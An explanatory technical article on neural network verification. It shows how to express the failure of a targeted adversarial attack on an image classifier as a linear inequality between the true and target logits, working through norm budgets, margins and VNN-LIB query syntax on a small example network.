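# Verifying that a targeted attack on an image classifier fails: the linear constraint on true and target logits

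## Image classifiers, logits and targeted attacks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. In a targeted attack, an attacker alters a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label the attacker has chosen. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a network's output meets some requirement for every input in a specified set. One such requirement is that no targeted attack of a given size can succeed. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) wrote this requirement as a single linear inequality between two of the numbers that a classifier computes before choosing a label.

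### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of brightness values, one per pixel for greyscale or three per pixel for colour. Researchers who study attacks usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1. The network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed, so an ordinary network always gives the same output for the same picture.

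The most important nonlinear function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A stack of layers with no nonlinear function would reduce to a single linear formula. A ReLU network can apply different linear formulas in different regions of the space of images, depending on which units output zero.

The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit and written z_k, for each class k. The classifier's label is the class with the highest logit, or the argmax of the logits.

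Many classifiers add a final step called softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice of treating these numbers as the probabilities of the classes. For the question of which label wins, softmax makes no difference. Divide the softmax value of class i by that of class j and the shared denominator cancels, which leaves p_i / p_j = e^(z_i − z_j). That ratio exceeds 1 exactly when z_i exceeds z_j, so the classes keep their order. A proof about labels can therefore stop at the logits and never touch an exponential.

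### The example network

Real classifiers have far too many weights to follow by hand. The small calculations from here on use a made-up network with two pixels, x1 and x2, and three classes, A, B and C. It has two hidden units (intermediate values between the pixels and the logits):

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.8)

and three logits:

- z_A = h1 + h2 + 0.5
- z_B = 2 h1
- z_C = 3 h1 − 0.4

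The unit h1 measures how much brighter the first pixel is than the second, and h2 measures how far the total brightness exceeds 0.8. For the original image (0.6, 0.4), x1 − x2 = 0.2 and x1 + x2 − 0.8 = 0.2, so both units equal 0.2. The logits are z_A = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9, z_B = 0.4 and z_C = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Softmax would turn them into roughly (0.475, 0.288, 0.236), keeping the same ranking. The classifier labels the image A, which is also the correct class for this image, its true label.

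### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Suppose an image x has true label y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a target label t different from y, then looks for an image close to x that the classifier labels t. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any label other than y. If the attacker finds such an image, it is called an adversarial example.

Carlini and Wagner define the two kinds this way, as does the US standards institute NIST in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use "specific" and "generic" errors instead, because older security research had already used "targeted" for attacks aimed at a particular user or set of samples.

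The best-known early targeted attack is in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network output a label chosen in advance, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They could only approximate the smallest change, since finding it exactly is hard. The altered pictures they display, which they chose at random, were all classified as "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, and the changes were hard to see.

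The standard example of an untargeted attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value of a photograph would increase the network's error on the correct label, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. That step is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, yet it changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave the photograph. The method pushes the image away from the correct class without specifying which label should replace it.

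According to Biggio and Roli, the first adversarial examples date from 2004, when Dalvi and others showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. Szegedy and others reported adversarial examples for deep image networks in 2013 and coined the term.

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, but the reverse isn't true. If an attacker wants a stop sign classified as a speed limit and the classifier labels it a tree, the targeted attack has failed. Targeted attacks are therefore harder to carry out, and ruling one out is a weaker guarantee than ruling out an untargeted one. In most later calculations on the example network, the attacker's target is label B.

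### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable, since anyone can run the network on the altered image and check the label, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the classifier resists attack. An attack searches a huge space of images, usually guided by the gradient (the rate at which the outputs change with each pixel). The search can fail because no image in that space fools the classifier, or because it missed one that does.

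The example network illustrates this. Brightening both pixels by 0.2, to (0.8, 0.6), changes the logits to (1.3, 0.4, 0.2). This increases A's lead, and an attacker who tried only this might conclude that the network is robust. But moving the first pixel up by 0.15 and the second down by 0.2, to (0.75, 0.2), changes the logits to (1.2, 1.1, 1.25) and the label to C, even though neither pixel moved by more than it did in the failed attempt.

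New attacks have been breaking published defences for a decade. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the smoothed outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried, so the distilled networks had been vulnerable even when the earlier attacks failed.

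Sometimes the stronger attack involves little that is new. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines, among others, a defence that combines several networks and whose inventors reported 48.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Tripling the attack's step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and three repetitions reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network already gets wrong and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%. Repeating it a few more times on the images the network still classified correctly reduced accuracy to 0%.

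Standardised test suites can still overestimate robustness. Under AutoAttack, a bundle of attacks that many researchers treat as the default test, a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced this to about 11% on 100 test images. The way the defence merged its internal predictions made the gradient useless for guiding an attack, so they attacked a copy that took a plain average instead. Many of the images that fooled the copy also fooled the original. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, cut the measured robustness of another CIFAR-10 defence from 58.61% to 29.52%. That network has extra "dummy" classes that count as correct answers, and conventional attacks often pushed images into them.

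Errors can also make an attack look more successful than it is. A bug in the first version of the evaluation by Zhang's team let the attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allowed. This kind of error is easy to catch by saving the altered images and using a separate program to measure the changes and rerun the classifier, but there is no comparable check for an attack that fails.

Random testing is even weaker. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to pictures of handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, and a network labelled 51% of them correctly. The same network labelled none of the adversarial versions correctly, although their distortion was less than a tenth as large.

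Carlini and Wagner note that an attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, while a lower bound requires a proof. The network is at most as robust as the best attack so far has shown.

### What a verifier proves

Enumeration will not provide that proof. A digit image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels; allow each pixel just three values and there are already about 10^374 versions of it. What a verifier does instead is reason about the whole set at once, using the network's weights. The statement it tries to prove has the general form

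for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y.

Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs under consideration and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For an attack on an image, X contains every image the attacker could produce from the original, within some limit on the size of the change, and Y contains the lists of logits for which the attack fails. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) call membership of X the pre-condition and membership of Y the post-condition. They also state the negation, which is that some x in X has an output outside Y. One such x, called a counterexample, is enough to refute the original statement.

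A proof of this kind can be short. If X is the set of all input images to the example network in which the first pixel is no brighter than the second, then x1 − x2 is zero or negative, so h1 = 0. Therefore z_B = 0 and z_C = −0.4, while z_A = h2 + 0.5 is at least 0.5 because h2 cannot be negative. The network labels every image in X as A, so no attack can find an exception there. This proof covers infinitely many images without testing any of them individually. Proofs for networks of realistic size use similar reasoning but are far longer, and people leave them to software.

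*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) lists three results that such software can return: the property holds, the property is violated, or the answer is unknown.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that answered "unknown" to every question would also be sound.

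Verifiers are usually designed to be fast rather than complete. Finding exactly which outputs a network can produce from X takes a lot of computation, so many methods compute a larger set that is easier to describe and certain to contain all of them. If the larger set lies inside Y, then so do the true outputs, and the proof is valid. If part of the larger set lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because that part may not contain any true outputs. Dvijotham and his co-authors propose a method of this type, which they call sound but incomplete.

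Soundness is essential in a verifier because a false proof is worse than none. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, therefore penalizes wrong answers heavily. In 2022, according to Brix and colleagues, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 100. When tools disagreed, a tool that reported a violation had to produce the counterexample or take the penalty. The competition is still running, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on its seventh edition, held in Lisbon, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vassilev and colleagues count formal verification among the most promising answers to attacks of this kind, and say its main limitation is the computation it requires.

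## The attack budget as a set of allowed images

Verifying that an attack fails requires a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. This limit is the budget, written ε (epsilon), and it determines the input set, which contains every image the attacker may produce from the original. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the original with a genuine image of the target class. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, so it can express a change to hundreds of pixels as one number. The two usual norms, L-infinity and L2, give input sets of very different shapes.

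### Boxes and balls

Write x0 for the original image, x for the altered one, and δ = x − x0 for the change, a list of n numbers with one entry per pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, ignoring its sign:

‖δ‖_∞ = max(|δ_1|, …, |δ_n|)

The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images:

‖δ‖_2 = √(δ_1² + … + δ_n²)

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The condition ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε is equivalent to n separate conditions, one for each pixel i, that keep its value between x0_i − ε and x0_i + ε. The input set is therefore a box, and any combination of values from these n intervals is an allowed image.

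Under an L2 budget the input set is a ball around x0, described by one quadratic constraint:

(x_1 − x0_1)² + … + (x_n − x0_n)² ≤ ε²

Here the pixels share the budget, so a large change to one leaves less for the others.

The two altered images tried earlier on the example network show the difference. Moving from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.75, 0.2), which changed the label to C, has L-infinity size 0.2 and L2 size √(0.0225 + 0.04) = 0.25. The harmless brightening to (0.8, 0.6) also has L-infinity size 0.2, but its L2 size is about 0.283. An L-infinity budget of 0.2 therefore allows both images, while an L2 budget of 0.25 allows only the harmful one.

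Dvijotham and colleagues' method works with any bounded set of inputs over which a computer can efficiently maximise a linear function. In one of their examples, the attacker can change at most k pixels, each by at most ε.

### Valid pixels and normalised pixels

The attacker must also produce a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. This constraint is easy to add because restricting a box to the valid range leaves another box. The interval for pixel i runs from max(0, x0_i − ε) to min(1, x0_i + ε). With a budget of 0.5, the first pixel of the example image can range from 0.1 to 1 instead of 0.1 to 1.1, and the second from 0 to 0.9 instead of −0.1 to 0.9.

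Restricting a ball to the valid range of pixel values produces a more complicated shape. It has flat faces wherever the ball extended beyond that range, and describing it takes the ball's quadratic constraint plus two linear constraints per pixel.

A verifier can ignore the valid pixel range and still be sound, because the larger set it checks contains every allowed image. But it may fail to prove a true property, or return a counterexample that is not a valid image because a pixel has negative brightness.

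Normalisation changes both the budget and the pixel limits. Many classifiers first subtract a fixed mean from each colour channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation s. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the size of a change, but the division turns a change of δ into δ/s. If s is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) in pixel units becomes about 0.125 in the numbers the network receives. With the same s and a mean of 0.5, the pixel limits 0 and 1 become −2 and 2.

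Channels usually have different standard deviations, so the box has sides of different lengths and the ball becomes an ellipsoid. Some verification methods allow for this directly. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives each coordinate of an L-infinity budget its own scale. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both boxes and ellipsoids by a list d of half-widths, one per coordinate.

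Another solution is to treat normalisation as the network's first layer, so that the budget can stay in pixel units. Verifiers already handle this layer's operations, which are only multiplication and addition.

Mixing up the two scales can make a valid proof misleading. If a user wants to allow changes of 8/255 in the actual picture but enters that budget in normalised units when s is 0.25, the verifier will check changes of only 2/255 in the picture.

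### The smallest value of a linear function

The effect of a budget is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, whose logits are linear functions of the pixels. The logit margin, which is the true label's logit minus the target's, is then also linear. It equals w·x + b, where w·x stands for w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n and w is the true label's weights minus the target's. The targeted attack fails on every allowed image if the smallest margin over the input set is positive.

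Since x = x0 + δ, we have w·x = w·x0 + w·δ. The first term is fixed, so the attacker can only try to make w·δ as negative as possible.

Under an L-infinity budget each pixel can be treated separately. The term w_i δ_i can't go below −ε|w_i|, and it reaches that value when the attacker moves pixel i by the full ε in the direction opposite to the sign of w_i. Adding up the terms gives −ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of w, so:

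smallest w·x over the box = w·x0 − ε‖w‖_1

The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues described earlier makes the same kind of move.

Under an L2 budget the best change points directly against w, so the attacker spends more of the budget on the pixels with larger weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ can't go below −‖w‖_2 ‖δ‖_2, and δ = −εw/‖w‖_2 reaches this limit while using the whole budget. Therefore:

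smallest w·x over the ball = w·x0 − ε‖w‖_2

Both formulas are cases of Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, which holds whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, so the dual of L-infinity is L1, and L2 is its own dual. If each coordinate has its own half-width d_i, as it does after normalisation, the amount to subtract is the q-norm of the list (w_1 d_1, …, w_n d_n). Chiu, Zhang and colleagues use this general version.

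The formulas are also useful for deep networks, which aren't linear, because many verifiers replace the network with a linear function that is never larger than the true margin, and then minimise that function over the input set.

For a numerical example, take a linear classifier for 784-pixel digit images. Let every entry of w be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let the margin at the original image be 1. Then ‖w‖_1 = 784 × 0.01 = 7.84, while ‖w‖_2 = √784 × 0.01 = 28 × 0.01 = 0.28. Ignoring the valid pixel range, the smallest margins are:

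- L-infinity: 1 − 7.84ε, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.128
- L2: 1 − 0.28ε, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 3.57

The attack is impossible below these critical budgets and succeeds above them. Changing any one pixel from black to white shifts the margin by only 0.01, so the attack changes all 784 pixels, each by about an eighth of the brightness range.

The valid range can raise both critical budgets. Suppose 300 of the pixels have positive weights, so darkening them would help the attacker, but they are already black. If the other 484 pixels have room to move, their weights have norms of 4.84 and 0.22, and the critical budgets rise to about 0.207 and 4.55. A verifier that ignored the range would still correctly certify budgets up to 0.128 or 3.57, but it would fail to certify the budgets between those values and the new critical ones.

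For a cut box, the attacker still minimizes the margin by setting each pixel to whichever end of its cut interval gives the lower margin. A cut ball has no single formula as simple as the dual norm. The attacker still moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, but only until the pixel reaches 0 or 1, and the remaining budget goes to the other pixels. A one-dimensional search can find the right proportion.

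### Why budgets in different norms don't convert

An L2 change of 3.57, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 3.57/28, or about 0.128. Both numbers therefore describe the same altered image, and the difference between them doesn't mean that the classifier is 28 times more robust to L2 attacks.

Dividing every L2 budget by 28 doesn't work either. Consider a second classifier whose margin depends on only 16 pixels, with weights of 0.49 or −0.49. Its ‖w‖_1 is again 7.84, so if the original margin is still 1, its critical L-infinity budget is also 0.128. But its ‖w‖_2 is 4 × 0.49 = 1.96, so its critical L2 budget is 0.51. The two classifiers are equally robust in L-infinity, but their critical L2 budgets differ by a factor of seven.

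Neither input set contains the other, because the two norms permit different kinds of change. An L2 budget of 3.57 lets the attacker turn twelve black pixels completely white, since √12 is about 3.46. An L-infinity budget of 0.2 allows none of those changes, but it lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.2 at once, which has an L2 size of 5.6 and far exceeds the L2 budget.

Some guarantees do carry over, because every change satisfies

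‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √n ‖δ‖_∞

A proof for an L-infinity budget ε therefore covers the L2 budget ε, and a proof for an L2 budget ε covers the L-infinity budget ε/√n. These conversions are valid, but the converted budget can be far below the true limit. For the 16-pixel classifier, an L2 proof up to 0.51 guarantees an L-infinity budget of only 0.018, although the true limit is 0.128.

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds* incurs this kind of loss because its methods mainly estimate how fast a network's output can change per unit of L2 distance. For an L-infinity box with equal half-widths ε, its simplest bound multiplies that rate by ε√n, the distance from the centre of the box to a corner.

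Published budgets can be misleading for the same reason. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an L2 budget of 24/255 for most of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested in *SDP-CROWN*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so spreading this budget evenly changes each value by less than 0.5/255. An L-infinity budget of 24/255 would let the attacker change every value by the full 24/255.

### Putting a ball inside a box

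Many verifiers accept only boxes. A box consists of two linear inequalities per pixel, which suits tools built on linear programming or on solvers for linear arithmetic, as well as tools that calculate a separate range for each unit of the network. In a ball, how far one pixel can change depends on how much the others change, and separate ranges can't express that.

Users of such a tool can still check an L2 budget by replacing the ball with the smallest box that contains it, whose half-width is also ε. This is sound, but a failed proof is inconclusive, because the failure may come from images in a corner of the box that the attacker can't reach. Chiu, Chen and colleagues point out that the corners are √n times as far from the original image as the edge of the ball.

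For a linear function the dual-norm formulas give the exact cost. The attacker can really lower the margin by ε‖w‖_2, while the box-based calculation assumes a drop of ε‖w‖_1. The ratio ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 depends on how the weights are spread:

| Weights in a 784-pixel image | Exaggeration | True critical L2 budget | Largest budget provable with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 weights of ±0.01 | 28 times | 3.57 | 0.128 |
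| 16 weights of ±0.49 | 4 times | 0.51 | 0.128 |
| One weight of 7.84 | None | 0.128 | 0.128 |

All three rows assume an original margin of 1 and ignore the valid pixel range. The factor is at most √n, and it reaches that bound only when all the weights have the same size.

Clipping the box to the valid pixel range helps little when the L2 budget is large. Once ε reaches 1, every pixel's interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the box contains every possible image. Chiu, Chen and colleagues used an L2 budget of exactly 1.0 for one of their MNIST networks. At that budget, a verifier using the box would have to prove that the true label beats the target on every image, including clean images of the target digit, a property no useful classifier has.

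Some tools use the ball for part of the calculation and a box for the rest. Bound propagation, the dominant approach for large networks, can minimise its final linear function over the ball, but it usually constructs that function from a surrounding box, which introduces the exaggeration at that earlier step.

### Which tools accept a quadratic constraint

A user can write the ball down exactly in VNN-LIB, the common file format for putting questions to verifiers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give a formal grammar that allows arithmetic expressions to be multiplied together, including expressions that contain variables. For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) and an L2 budget of 0.25, the constraint is one assertion:

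```
(assert (<= (+ (* (- X[0] 0.6) (- X[0] 0.6))
               (* (- X[1] 0.4) (- X[1] 0.4)))
            0.0625))
```

The last number is 0.25². According to Roy and colleagues, version 1.0 offered the same arithmetic operations but had no formal syntax, and solvers implemented incompatible variants of it.

A solver doesn't have to support everything the grammar permits. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced named sublanguages for describing what each solver can handle and a standard command for reporting it. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered solver, runs its `supports` command and records the output. Users can then search with `--arithmetic POLY` for solvers that accept polynomial arithmetic, which includes squared pixel differences. The database's introduction doesn't name any solvers that declare this support, so the evidence about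 particular tools comes mainly from their own papers and manuals.

That evidence is mixed. Chiu, Chen and colleagues ran two verifiers, LP-All and BM-Full, with the L2 ball as the input constraint. Two others, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, use a mixed-integer programming solver (a general optimiser that can handle whole-number variables) to find extra constraints that tighten their bounds. The researchers added the L2 constraint to the solver's problem so that it would account for the ball as well as the surrounding box. In their 2026 follow-up, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues kept BICCOS but left out GCP-CROWN because they found it couldn't generate proper constraints of this kind for L2 attacks.

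*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) handles both norms for networks whose hidden units have only two possible outputs. For L2, it adds a non-negative variable for each pixel and splits the constraint into several inequalities. In preliminary tests, this worked better than giving the solver the quadratic constraint directly.

These experiments show that a method can handle a ball of given centre and radius, but not that it accepts any quadratic constraint a user might write in a VNN-LIB file. General descriptions of a tool may not show this either. Wu and colleagues (2024) say that the verifier Marabou 2.0 checks sets of linear and non-linear constraints, but a verifier needs non-linear constraints just to represent ReLUs, so the description doesn't establish that users can impose a quadratic constraint on the pixels.

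The software between the user and the solver can impose its own limits. Vehicle, for example, is a language for writing specifications, which it then passes to verifiers. According to the manual page *Verifying a specification*, an older version allowed variables to appear only linearly, so its users couldn't have written the L2 constraint even if the solver supported it.

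## The attacker's goal as one linear inequality

The budget determines which images the attacker may use. The rest of the property describes the outputs for which the attack fails, using only the logits of the true label y and the target label t.

### The vector c and its half-space

Dvijotham and colleagues describe the acceptable outputs with a vector c that has one entry per class. The target's entry is +1, the true label's is −1, and every other entry is 0. The set of acceptable outputs is

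S_out = {z : c·z ≤ 0}

Multiplying out gives c·z = z_t − z_y, so an output belongs to this set when the target's logit is no higher than the true label's. In the example network, the classes are in the order A, B, C, the true label is A and the target is B, so c is (−1, 1, 0). The original image has logits (0.9, 0.4, 0.2), which give c·z = −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5, so its output is acceptable.

A set like S_out is called a half-space. The equation c·z = 0 describes a flat surface that divides the space of all possible logits in two, and S_out consists of one side and the surface itself. For the example network, the surface is the plane z_A = z_B. Changing C's logit alone cannot move an output across this plane, because C's entry in c is zero. Adding the same number to all three logits cannot either, because the entries of c sum to zero.

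Half-spaces suit verifiers because the worst output is the one with the largest c·z, so the verifier only has to maximise a single linear function of the outputs. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, stores the output constraints it reads from a property file as half-space objects, according to its documentation page *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*. Dvijotham and colleagues' general form allows any finite number of constraints c·z + d ≤ 0, each with its own c and constant d, and their method checks them one at a time. A single targeted attack needs only one such constraint, with d = 0.

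The same comparison would work on probabilities, since softmax preserves the order of the logits. But the verifier would then have to handle exponentials and a division, and approximating them could prevent it from proving that the attack fails.

### Ties and signs

The set S_out includes ties, because z_t = z_y gives c·z = 0, but Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as the set where the true label has the higher logit. Their test does exclude ties, because they accept the property only if the maximum of c·z over the input set is below 0. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) are also inconsistent about ties in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*. They write that an upper bound of zero is enough for a proof, which would allow ties, but their formula requires the bound to be below zero.

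The label of a tied output depends on the software. Many libraries return the tied class that comes first in the list, so the attack would fail if the true label were class 3 and the target class 7, but succeed if the two were swapped. Treating a tie as a violation is the cautious choice, and it makes very little difference because a computed bound is rarely exactly zero.

The other thing to settle is the sign. Dvijotham and colleagues maximise z_t − z_y and want a negative result. It is equally valid to minimise the logit margin, z_y − z_t, and want a positive one. The margin is −c·z, so the smallest margin over the input set is minus the largest c·z, and a proof in one form is a proof in the other. From here on, the pairwise property for target t is the claim

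z_y(x) − z_t(x) > 0 for every image x in the input set,

and a counterexample is an image in that set whose margin is zero or negative. Anyone comparing this with published results should check which sign the paper uses, since an upper bound of −0.3 on c·z and a lower bound of 0.3 on the margin are the same result.

### Folding c into the last layer

In most classifiers the layer that produces the logits is linear. If h is the list of values coming out of the last hidden layer, each logit has the form z_k = w_k·h + b_k, with its own weights w_k and constant b_k. The margin is then

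z_y − z_t = (w_y − w_t)·h + (b_y − b_t)

This difference is also linear in h, so a single row of weights can replace the whole last layer. The new network has one output, the margin, and the property to verify is that this output is always positive. The replacement is exact, and it reduces the last layer of a thousand-class classifier from 1,000 rows to one. Dvijotham and colleagues note the same subtraction for linear classifiers, where the pixels take the place of h.

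In the example network z_A = h1 + h2 + 0.5 and z_B = 2 h1, so the single output is

z_A − z_B = h2 − h1 + 0.5

At the original image both hidden units equal 0.2 and the margin is 0.5, as before.

Folding also prevents a common false alarm, in which the ranges of the two logits overlap even though B can't overtake A. Suppose the attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.2, so the first pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second from 0.2 to 0.6. On this box A's logit can fall as low as 0.5 and B's can rise as high as 1.2, but not in the same image, because the unit h1 raises both logits together. A's logit is lowest at images such as (0.4, 0.4), where B's is 0, and B's is highest at (0.8, 0.2), where A's is 1.3.

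The margin is at least 0.1 everywhere on this box. If h1 is zero, the margin is at least 0.5. If h1 is positive, then h1 equals x1 − x2, and since h2 is at least x1 + x2 − 0.8, the margin is at least 2 x2 − 0.3. The second pixel, x2, is at least 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.1 in this case.

### Requiring more than a bare win

A margin of 0.0001 satisfies the property, but a user may want a larger one. Setting d = m in the general form gives the condition c·z + m < 0, which holds exactly when the margin is above m.

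The number m has a meaning in terms of probabilities. Softmax makes the ratio p_y / p_t equal to e^(z_y − z_t), so

z_y − z_t = log(p_y / p_t)

where log is the natural logarithm. A margin above log r therefore means that the true label's probability is more than r times the target's. For r = 10 the required margin is about 2.30, and for r = 1 it is 0, which is the original property.

The example network falls well short of r = 10. Its margin at the original image is 0.5, so A is only e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as B. Under the attacker's budget of 0.2, the worst margin is 0.1 and the worst ratio is about 1.11.

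With a nonzero offset, the result also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit leaves all the labels unchanged, so it can't affect the plain property, but it squares every probability ratio. A network could therefore pass the r = 10 test after doubling without resisting attacks any better. Comparing two networks by their offsets makes sense only if their softmax probabilities are comparable.

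Offsets can turn a requirement about one output into a comparison between two. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* does this for a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One requirement is that the score for the advice "Clear-of-Conflict" never falls below −1500. The example uses a MathWorks function that checks only whether the network always picks the right class, so it adds a linear layer with two outputs, the score plus 1500 and a constant 0. If the first output is always larger, the requirement holds. The function verified the requirement for all 45 networks.

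### Why a minimum probability is different

It may seem more natural to ask that the true label's probability stay above some floor q, such as 0.5 or 0.9. With three or more classes, no single linear inequality on the logits expresses this. Dividing the softmax formula through by e^(z_y) turns the condition p_y ≥ q into

the sum of e^(−(z_y − z_k)) over all classes k other than y ≤ (1 − q)/q

Every class contributes its own exponential, so the boundary of the allowed set is curved.

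The boundary is curved, as an example with three classes and q = 0.5 shows. The right-hand side is then 1. Margins of 0.405 over one rival and 1.099 over the other give 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so that point is on the boundary, and so is the point with the two margins swapped. A flat boundary would also contain the point halfway between them, where both margins are 0.752. At that point, however, the sum is about 0.943 and the true label's probability is about 0.515, so the point is inside the allowed set.

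With two classes, the sum has one term and the condition is linear, requiring a margin of at least log(q/(1 − q)). With K classes, the margin over each rival must still be at least this large, but that no longer guarantees the probability floor q. Margins of at least log((K − 1)q/(1 − q)) over every rival do guarantee it. For ten classes and q = 0.9, the necessary margin is about 2.20 and the sufficient margin is about 4.39. A user could prove the floor by proving nine linear inequalities at 4.39, but this would fail for some networks that meet the floor.

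The alternative is to keep softmax in the network and put the floor on its output, where p_y ≥ q is a simple linear constraint. The verifier must then handle softmax, which some can. For example, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, list softmax among its supported functions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

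### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

To hand the property to a verifier, the user normally supplies the network as a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the question in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the standard language for general-purpose logic solvers, as Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. By convention, names beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and names beginning with Y for its outputs, counting from zero. For the example network and a budget of 0.2, the query is:

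```
; the two pixels
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
; the logits of A, B and C
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

; the input set
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.8))
(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))

; B's logit is at least A's
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so the last line means Y_1 ≥ Y_0. This is the attacker's goal, and it takes one line whatever the image size, while the input part takes two assertions per pixel. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, mention an image query of a couple of thousand lines.

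Version 2.0 declares the network explicitly and uses square brackets for indices:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.6))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

A complete file also opens with a line stating the VNN-LIB version. The numbers in brackets after `real` give the shape of the input and output, and `real` means the solver should treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Roy and colleagues explain that the user links the name f to an ONNX model when calling the solver, so the query still works if someone re-exports the model under another name.

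Daggitt announced version 2.0 in December 2025, along with parsing libraries meant to make switching easy for solver developers. The programme of a January 2026 workshop on the VNN-COMP website lists both 1.0 and 2.0 as benchmark formats.

The same assertion can include an offset. To require that A be more than ten times as probable as B, the user replaces the last line of the 1.0 query with `(assert (>= (+ Y_1 2.303) Y_0))`. Rounding log 10 up from 2.3026 to 2.303 makes the requirement stricter, so a proof still guarantees the intended ratio.

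### The query describes the counterexample

The last assertion in both listings is deliberately the opposite of the property. The user wants A's logit to be higher than B's, but the assertion requires B's to be at least as high as A's. A VNN-LIB query is satisfiable ("sat") if some input makes all the assertions true at once, and unsatisfiable ("unsat") otherwise. *VNN-COMP 2025* therefore treats each specification as the definition of a counterexample, so unsat means that the property is proved, and sat, with an input that satisfies every assertion, means that it is violated. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the terms the same way.

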